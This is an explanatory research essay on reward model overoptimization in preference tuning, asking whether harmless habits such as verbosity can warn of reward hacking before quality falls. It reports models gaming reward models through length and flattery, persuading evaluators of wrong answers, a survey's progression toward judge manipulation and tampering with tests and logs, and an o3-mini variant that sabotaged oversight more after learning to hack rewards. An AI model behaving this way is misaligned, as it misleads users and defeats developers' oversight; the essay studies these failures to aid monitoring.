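# Harmless stylistic artifacts as early warning signs of reward model exploitation

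## Reward models, stylistic habits and what an early warning must show

Chatbots built on large language models tend to favor long answers, bulleted lists, bold text, compliments to the user and certain words such as "delve". Most of these habits are harmless. Some come from preference tuning, the stage of training in which developers adjust a model toward responses that people like. Preference tuning can also make a model less accurate, overconfident or dishonest. If experiments showed that the harmless habits reliably appear first, developers could watch for them and stop a training run before the damage occurs.

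### How preference tuning works

A newly pretrained language model has learned only to continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with loosely related political facts and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training that included human preferences, answered in two sentences and stopped.

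The standard recipe for that further training comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also ranked four to nine model-written responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used pairs like these, from 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score for how much people would like a given response. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO repeatedly adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its responses scored higher. The model being adjusted is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response.

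The reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the winner. If a response is given a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 if it wins and 1.31 if it loses. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter. Adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 5 has no meaning on its own.

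This penalty does not depend on why a person chose one response over another. Helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and personal taste all go into one number, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* stresses. People also disagree about which response is better, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Any property that is slightly more common in winning responses than in losing ones will help a reward model predict such data, whether or not it makes a response better.

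A policy trained to maximize the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used this reward for a response y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when π makes a response more likely than π₀ does. Its average over responses from π is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀ and is zero when the two are identical. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, and β plays the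 same role.

### From a slight preference to a fixed habit

The penalty slows a bad habit but does not prevent it. Lambert derives the exact form of the best possible policy for the objective above. Under that policy, the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. The starting policy gives a one-line answer half the time and a five-paragraph answer the other half, and both contain the same correct fact. In the comparison data people chose the longer response 60% of the time, and the reward model has learned that and nothing else. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference is a lead of 0.41 points. The best policy then depends on β:

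| Penalty strength β | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, the policy uses a style nearly every time even if people preferred it only three times in five. This does little harm because the answer is still factually correct.

If the long answer is wrong, and the reward model gives 0.30 points for being correct and 0.41 for being long, the wrong answer scores about 0.11 points higher than the correct one. At β = 0.1, the policy produces the wrong answer about three times in four. The reward model has the same flaw in both cases, but length competes with correctness only in this one.

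Real preference data often has the skew that the example assumes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, reports that longer responses are over-represented among the winners and that training greatly amplifies even a slight skew. But the skew varies between datasets. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared preference datasets that each paired winning responses from one model with losing responses from another. Length was a trivial shortcut in the datasets from Qwen and Gemma models, but not in those from Olmo 2.

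The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1984 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting in *Lecture 9* of a course that accompanies the book. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new ones. Under Goodhart's law, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but that reward diverges from what people want. True quality typically improves early in training and declines later, and researchers call the decline overoptimization.

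### Artifacts, hacks and failures

An artifact here means a visible stylistic habit that training produced and that is harmless by itself. A reward hack gets a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend. A consequential failure is a loss that users would care about, such as wrong answers, false confidence or deception. These categories overlap. Padding a correct boiling point out to five paragraphs is an artifact and also a mild reward hack. Frequent section headers may be an artifact but not a hack, if the contractors who wrote the sample answers liked headers.

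Deciding whether a preference for length is a flaw requires a controlled comparison. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used math questions because a correct answer can be a bare result or run to hundreds of words. The researchers had a model pad correct answers to an average of 477 words. By their standard, length should not affect the score when answers are equally correct, and a wrong answer should never outscore a right one because it is wordier.

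Developers also need to measure consequential failures independently of human approval, because approval can rise while accuracy does not. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes research in which preference-tuned models became more persuasive and human evaluators accepted their wrong answers more often, so a developer who checked only human ratings would have thought the models were improving.

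### Three ways a habit could predict a failure

The simplest possibility is that harmless stylistic habits and more serious exploitation share a cause. A reward model that gives points for length may well give points for other things it should not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists length, style and formatting among the features that preference models rely on too heavily. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier research on a more worrying feature, agreement with the user's beliefs, which was among the best predictors of what people preferred. The preference model in that research favored flattering responses over truthful ones. If one reward model has both flaws, growing length is a sign that training is optimizing a faulty reward. The sign may not come early, though, because flattery may grow just as fast. A reward model can also overvalue length while scoring truthfulness correctly.

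Another possibility is that training exploits simple features before complex ones. Length, for example, is easy for a reward model to detect and for a policy to produce. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked how strongly reward models separated the winner from the loser in individual preference pairs during training. On most pairs the separation stayed near zero. Where it was strong, the models were mostly favoring the longer response, even on pairs where that was the wrong choice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, extends the idea into a progression from surface features such as verbosity and flattery to fabricated reasoning, then manipulation of the judge, and finally tampering with tests and logs. This account is the most attractive one for monitoring because it implies that simple exploits appear before serious ones. The evidence for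 the progression is weaker than it may appear. *A Long Way to Go* is about what reward models learn, not the order in which policies go wrong, and the survey arranges findings from different models and different kinds of training, which does not establish that any single run goes through the stages in order.

The last possibility is that learning a harmless hack gives the policy a broader tendency to pursue reward. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small case in which the reward included 0.02 points for each message an agent sent during certain phases. The agent began sending duplicate messages, and then began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, reports a more serious case. A version of o3-mini trained to hack rewards also did more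 to sabotage oversight in the researchers' tests, while a comparison model did less. But these models had learned to cheat, and it is not obvious that a model that has learned to write long answers has learned anything similar.

The three accounts imply different results when a developer suppresses the habit. If learning the habit also teaches the model a tendency to hack, early suppression should prevent some of the later harm. If the habit and the failure share a cause, suppressing the habit leaves the faulty reward in place and removes an early warning of the failure.

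### The rival explanation

Many stylistic habits may have little or nothing to do with a faulty reward model. They could come from pretraining, the sample answers in supervised fine-tuning, or what people really prefer.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that these stylistic habits originate outside preference tuning. The study counted 24 stylistic features in the output of 13 models and compared the rates with those in human-written text. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with no preference tuning, used "delve into" at about 178 times the human rate. Mahapatra attributes the habits to users mostly asking for explanations, since formal explanatory writing has more headers and lists than text in general. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the overall deviation from human writing did not differ significantly. Mahapatra concluded that alignment training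 does not make the deviation worse, but the evidence is too weak to support that. The deviation grew in three of the four pairs, thirteenfold in OLMo-1B, and with so few pairs and such uneven features, a real effect could easily miss significance.

Other evidence suggests that a single habit can have more than one source. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for 21 overused words in scientific abstracts, news, Wikipedia and several regional varieties of English, and found no evidence that training data explained the overuse. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, traced models through two post-training pipelines. The conventions that distinguish one model's responses from another's emerged during supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization then strengthened some differences and weakened others.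 *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) similarly proposes that models get their tendency to use em dashes from training data, and that post-training determines how strong it is.

A reward model that recorded human taste with perfect accuracy could also produce a conspicuous stylistic habit. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favor detailed responses, which tend to be long, so the correct relation between length and reward may not be zero. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) built 30 pairs of scientific abstracts, matched for length, in which one version had many more of the words that a tuned Llama model overuses. Across 4,039 ratings, people chose that version 52.4% of the time, a tiny but statistically significant preference. With β at 0.1, the formula in the boiling-point example turns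 that preference into a shift from an even split to 72% against 28%.

Habits with these origins would appear in both good and bad training runs. A monitor can partly correct for this by measuring how often a habit appears before preference tuning and tracking the change. This works less well for habits that people really like, because tuning toward real preferences also changes how often those habits appear.

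### What a warning sign must show

A useful warning has to come before the damage. Its lead time is the amount of training between the first alarm and the measured fall in true quality. Measuring lead time requires saving copies of the policy throughout a run and measuring the style and quality of each. A finished model that is both verbose and inaccurate is not evidence of lead time, because either fault could have come first.

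The warning must also be rare when nothing is wrong, and stylistic signals are at a disadvantage here because style can also change during successful training. In Lambert's side-by-side comparisons of open models before and after DPO, the tuned models kept the same facts but rearranged them under headers and numbered lists. One of those model families was Tülu 3, whose DPO stage also improved math, coding and instruction-following. A warning triggered by more lists would have been a false alarm in that case. A fair test therefore needs healthy runs as well as damaged ones, and the rarer real damage is, the fewer false alarms a developer can tolerate.

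Finally, the signal has to add something to what developers already measure. The reward curve is a weak signal because it rises in both good and bad runs, and *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it can mislead on its own. KL divergence is better, but Wang and colleagues note that it adds up every departure from the starting policy regardless of direction, and a flattering tone can add very little to it. A second reward model is a stronger check. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one and scored it with both. When the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks of the first model. However, if a preference for length ran through all the data, both models would learn it and their scores would rise together. A simple word count could catch the exploitation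 in that case.

Word counts are appealing largely because they are easy to compute. But Wang and colleagues compare tracking individual features to "whack-a-mole", and they point out that a measure comes under optimization pressure itself once developers use it to stop or penalize training. Goodhart's law therefore applies to warning signs too. For example, a developer who starts penalizing long answers can no longer infer much from short ones.

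## How true quality rises and then falls under optimization

Measuring lead time requires knowing when true quality began to fall, and the most direct way to find out is to ask people. OpenAI researchers did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using the same reward model but varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting policy than others. People then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by humans. A little optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

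Measuring a detailed curve requires many human comparisons, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

The researchers treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward, as the true quality of a response. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model picked the winner of each pair. The researchers generated 100,000 of these artificial comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxies learned the gold model's preferences from examples, just as an ordinary reward model learns human preferences.

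The researchers then optimized against the proxies using PPO, which updates the policy, and best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization. Under both methods, the gold reward averaged over many prompts rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One riddle from the paper's appendix, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates what best-of-n selected using a proxy with only 12 million parameters.

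| n | Selected answer | Words | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | 49 | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 9 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 2 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 14 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 22 | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 21 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
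| 30,000 | A pothole | 25 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer had the highest proxy score at n = 10, but longer, wrong answers overtook it as n increased. The longest answer had the lowest proxy score, and seven answers to a single riddle are too few to reveal a trend, so this example does not show that the proxy rewarded length. Gao and colleagues did not report average response lengths, so we cannot tell from their data whether answers grew longer before the gold reward fell.

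The last row also shows a weakness of the method, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. A fall in gold reward means the proxy has diverged from the model that labeled its training data, which is not quite the same as a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues give a related problem as their main limitation: the experiment cannot capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

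### The two curves and their peaks

To compare runs, the researchers plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so n = 1,000 gives a KL of 5.9. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, later proved that this expression is an upper bound, not the exact value. If a model can give only two answers, both equally likely, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is close to the true KL when each response is so improbable that n samples rarely include a duplicate, which is a reasonable assumption for paragraphs of text but not for one-word answers.

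KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d = √KL. They found that these formulas fit the gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimization reduces it. This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

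The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The peak is therefore at

d = α/(2β)

where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d, and its slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

where the gold reward is β times d.

Here is how best-of-n would behave with α = 1 and β = 0.25. These values are illustrative and do not come from the study.

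| n | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold reward peaks at a KL of 4, or n of about 147. By n = 60,000 it has fallen back to roughly its level at n = 4. But the curve is quite flat near the top, and any n from 16 to 1,000 achieves about 90% or more of the maximum, so a warning that came slightly after the peak would still be useful.

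The peak under reinforcement learning is harder to predict because its position depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL of 7.4, but reducing β to 0.4 moves it to 20. A developer with only rough estimates of the two constants could not use the formula to decide in advance when to stop training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then successfully used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training because it implies an infinitely steep slope at d = 0. The researchers tried alternatives without this defect, but they fitted and extrapolated worse.

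Other research has found the same rise and fall without a gold reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), standard best-of-n raised and then lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO.

True reward does not always rise and then fall as optimization increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possibilities: it can rise throughout, fall and then recover, or fall from the beginning. If it falls from the beginning, no signal can give advance warning.

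### Why more proxy reward can mean less quality

An imperfect proxy does not have to make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random noise. Choosing high-scoring responses then partly means choosing lucky ones. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, each additional point of proxy score brings, on average, this much true quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

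If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, each one-point gain in the proxy score brings an expected gain of only 0.8 points in true quality. Noise of this kind can never make true quality fall as the proxy score rises, so it cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any the proxy saw in training, and they illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the proxy would learn that longer is better without limit. Optimization would then produce answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where extra words no longer help. In a footnote, they report seeing this problem in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

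Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reached a similar diagnosis and tested a remedy. During training, they periodically refitted the reward model to the original comparisons, reweighted to correct for the change in the policy's responses. This made the reward model more accurate and improved the final policy without new human labels. One would expect this improvement if unfamiliar responses are a large part of the problem.

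Length can also mislead a proxy in a less damaging way. Informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy may learn to reward length as a sign of information. Optimizing against it then yields longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like ordinary noise in their data, wasting some of the optimization without reversing the gains. Longer answers could therefore accompany either a harmless inefficiency or a real decline in quality. On this account, a developer would learn more from checking whether answers have become longer than those in the comparison data than from checking whether they have become longer at all.

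### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models could be optimized further before true quality began to fall. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β decreased smoothly as the proxies grew. Under the formula, a smaller β means that true quality peaks after more optimization and at a higher value.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not raise it.

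Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence that policy size is irrelevant.

The KL penalty, the most popular safeguard, raised the proxy reward a policy earned at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who relies on the penalty still has to know where on the curve to stop.

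Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during the run should help more. If a developer does this k times at equal distances, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak then moves to k times the original distance, which is k² times the KL. Those assumptions are optimistic. According to Wang and colleagues, later research found that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, but each round brings a smaller gain.

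### Why KL is not a common scale

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both while the gold reward rose and while it fell from overoptimization. Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy, and its KL grows roughly with log n. PPO builds each update on the previous one, so without a KL penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At a KL where best-of-n is well past its peak gold reward, PPO could still be well short of its own peak.

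When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike, although PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score at first and reached a higher peak. KL is still useful for comparing runs of the same kind, but a developer cannot take a KL alarm threshold from a best-of-n experiment and apply it to a PPO run.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

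Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Suppose the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m responses is then about σ√(2 log m) better than average. M comparisons can include at most 2M different responses, so even a developer who used the data perfectly could identify only a response about σ√(2 log 2M) better than average. A KL budget of K also limits the gain to σ√(2K). The smaller of these two limits determines the gain.

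To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and the difference between the two logarithmic fits was clear only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added enough random noise to change a third of the labels.

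Data has steeply diminishing returns under this rule. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by 40%. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons adds less than 3%.

The rule also suggests a KL budget K close to log M, which a developer could set before training starts. For 300,000 comparisons this is 12.6, and the full theory gives a lower figure because only some of the data is relevant to any one prompt. The experiments did not reach 12.6, since the largest n was 8,192, which corresponds to a KL of only 8.0. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future research. Since PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n, the right budget for a PPO run could be quite different.

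### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that trying to avoid the problem by choosing the reward model that scores best on a test set can backfire. They studied judges that compare two short stories and write a verdict instead of a score. "Answer-Only" judges learned from examples and gave the verdict immediately. "Thinking" judges were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and reasoned before giving theirs. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on story pairs ranked by Reddit votes.

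Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size tested. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the winner of each pair. In seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate Answer-Only judge produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. Similarly, a version of one Thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

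One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a Thinking judge of the same size shows how far the two scores can diverge. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Training step | Gold Elo | Elo from the judge used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 803 | 1808 |
| 460 | 501 | 1972 |

The columns use separate scales, so only changes within each column are meaningful. These changes imply that the judge used in training would prefer the later policy's story about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would prefer it about 15% of the time. Ratings could also shift quickly between checkpoints. At step 450, this policy led one trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge by 577 to 414 in gold Elo, but ten steps later it trailed by 501 to 542. A developer who compared the two policies at a single checkpoint could badly misjudge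 them.

Test-set accuracy may have failed because the test responses didn't come from the policies being evaluated. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking when they were accurate on responses from other sources but inaccurate on the policy's own. People wrote the stories in Raychev and colleagues' test set, but the judges later had to evaluate stories written by policies.

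Policy size appears to affect when quality peaks more than Gao and colleagues found, though they measured the peak in KL and not in steps. With the 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the largest policy peaked around step 130 and the two smallest around step 460, near the end of the run. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the DPO regularization, which works like a KL penalty, peak gold Elo rose from 357 to 1122 and the recorded KL rose too. The weakest setting gave the best policy, so an alarm based on KL alone would have flagged the best run.

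The comparison between kinds of judges is less certain than the seven-of-eight result suggests, because the gold judge was itself an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family and may have favored policies trained by similar judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. Regardless of any such bias, the gold and training judges came to disagree sharply during the Thinking run.

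### The signals available during training

In both Gao and colleagues' experiments and the Thinking run, the proxy score kept rising after true quality peaked, so a developer could not have used it to detect the decline. The fitted curves do not help either, because estimating α and β requires measuring gold reward at several points, and a developer who can do that can look for the peak directly. In practice, measuring true quality requires human judgments or reliable tests, which are too expensive to run continuously. A cheaper signal would help, even if it only showed when those measurements were worth making.

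Signals other than the proxy score can help decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used MOP, a statistical detector of reward hacking, for early stopping with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. This substantially improved the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, and beat training with a KL penalty. MOP does not measure style, though, so its success does not show that counting words or bullet points would also work.

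These studies offer only fragmentary evidence about style. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes eight summaries from a heavily overoptimized policy, and all eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and a misspelling of "thought". A simple word counter would have caught this. But these summaries are nearly unreadable, so the repeated wording is part of the failure rather than a harmless artifact that preceded it. The paper does not report how often the phrases appeared in summaries from less optimized policies.

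The story-writing experiments are harder to interpret. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only run's best checkpoint began with the same line. These stories also repeated lines more often than those from the Thinking run. Yet the gold judge rated the Answer-Only policy higher, so a monitor that counted repeated openings would have raised a false alarm, unless the gold judge was wrong. The second judge preferred the Answer-Only policy's story in only 17 of 40 comparisons in this setting, but that sample is too small to settle whether the gold judge was right.

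Lambert notes that too much preference tuning can make a model verbose or sycophantic even without measurable reward hacking. This is another way a stylistic warning sign can appear while the gold reward is still rising. These experiments don't show how often that happens, or how often style changes before a real decline, because none of them tracked a stylistic feature throughout a run and compared when it changed with when the gold reward fell.

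## Response length under reinforcement learning

Length is the easiest stylistic habit to measure. Researchers noticed early on that reinforcement learning makes answers longer, but most dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu, Goyal and Durrett, 2023) investigated the cause. The models it used are now outdated, but its method for separating the effect of length from other improvements is still useful.

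The experiments used PPO to train fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B on three datasets, each with its own reward model. WebGPT has 19,600 examples in which people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical Stack Exchange forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. A model wrote both replies in each pair, and an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" made one worse.

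Answers grew longer in all three cases. The mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

The reward models gave higher scores to longer answers, so a policy could raise its reward just by writing more. To find out how much of the gain came from this, Singhal and colleagues calculated what they called the non-length reward gain:

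1. Sort the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bucket, subtract the mean reward before PPO from the mean reward after it.
3. Average these differences, giving each bucket a weight equal to the number of answers in it.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers before training and 100 after:

| Length in tokens | Before PPO | After PPO | Gain within bucket |
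|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 | 80 answers, mean reward 0.0 | 20 answers, mean reward 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 181–200 | 20 answers, mean reward 0.8 | 80 answers, mean reward 0.9 | 0.1 |

The overall mean reward rises from 0.16 to 0.74, a gain of 0.58. Answers of similar length improve by only 0.1, so 17% of the gain (0.1/0.58) doesn't come from length. The rest comes from writing more long answers and fewer short ones.

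The real results varied a great deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

Stack may have the highest share partly because its answers were already close to the length limit, which left them little room to grow. The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable because answers before and after PPO overlapped so little in length that few buckets contained both. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the non-length share was 15%, which is still small.

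This calculation also counts any improvement that comes with the extra words as an effect of length. One WebGPT question asked which mixture a strong magnet could separate. Before PPO, the policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then added more than 150 words of explanation, some of it wrong. The longer answer was worse for another question, which asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The policy went from one sensible sentence about muscle memory to a long paragraph that concluded it was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort".

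### A reward that only counts tokens

To see how much the learned reward models contributed beyond length, the researchers replaced them with a formula:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The formula scores an answer only by its length. An answer of exactly L tokens, the target length, scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. The target is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

They then compared each trained policy with its starting policy. Twelve simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, chose the better of two answers. For comparison, they also sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest. The table gives win rates against the starting policy, with mean lengths in parentheses.

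| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

The learned reward models did no better, or barely better, than the length-only formula. This doesn't mean that the judges simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the average answer from length-only training, yet it won only about half the time. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training on RLCD produced even longer answers, averaging 163 tokens, and the win rate fell to 51%.

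The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by adding description. If so, a reward for length alone can make answers more useful, at least up to a point.

### Tracing the habit to the reward model

The researchers tried several ways to stop PPO from lengthening answers. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training cut the mean length from 230 to 128 tokens. The reward was 0.30 points lower, but the policy still won 49% of comparisons with the standard PPO policy, so the extra hundred tokens made almost no difference to the judges' preferences. The same change worked less well on RLCD, where the win rate against standard PPO was 41%. Subtracting points for length stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack. In a later experiment, a length penalty made a model overconfident.

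Every intervention on PPO that trained successfully still left answers longer than they were at the start, so the researchers turned to the reward models and their training data. They measured how strongly length correlated with reward among eight answers to the same prompt, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. They also trained new reward models on balanced data, discarding pairs of answers until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, and by the same amounts.

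| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Length-reward correlation | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy before and after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% |

The WebGPT data showed the weakest preference for longer answers but produced the reward model that depended on length the most. Balancing the data by length removed that dependence but left the model's accuracy barely above chance, so it had apparently learned little else. Balancing hardly changed the correlation between reward and length on RLCD, but it worked well on Stack. There, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time.

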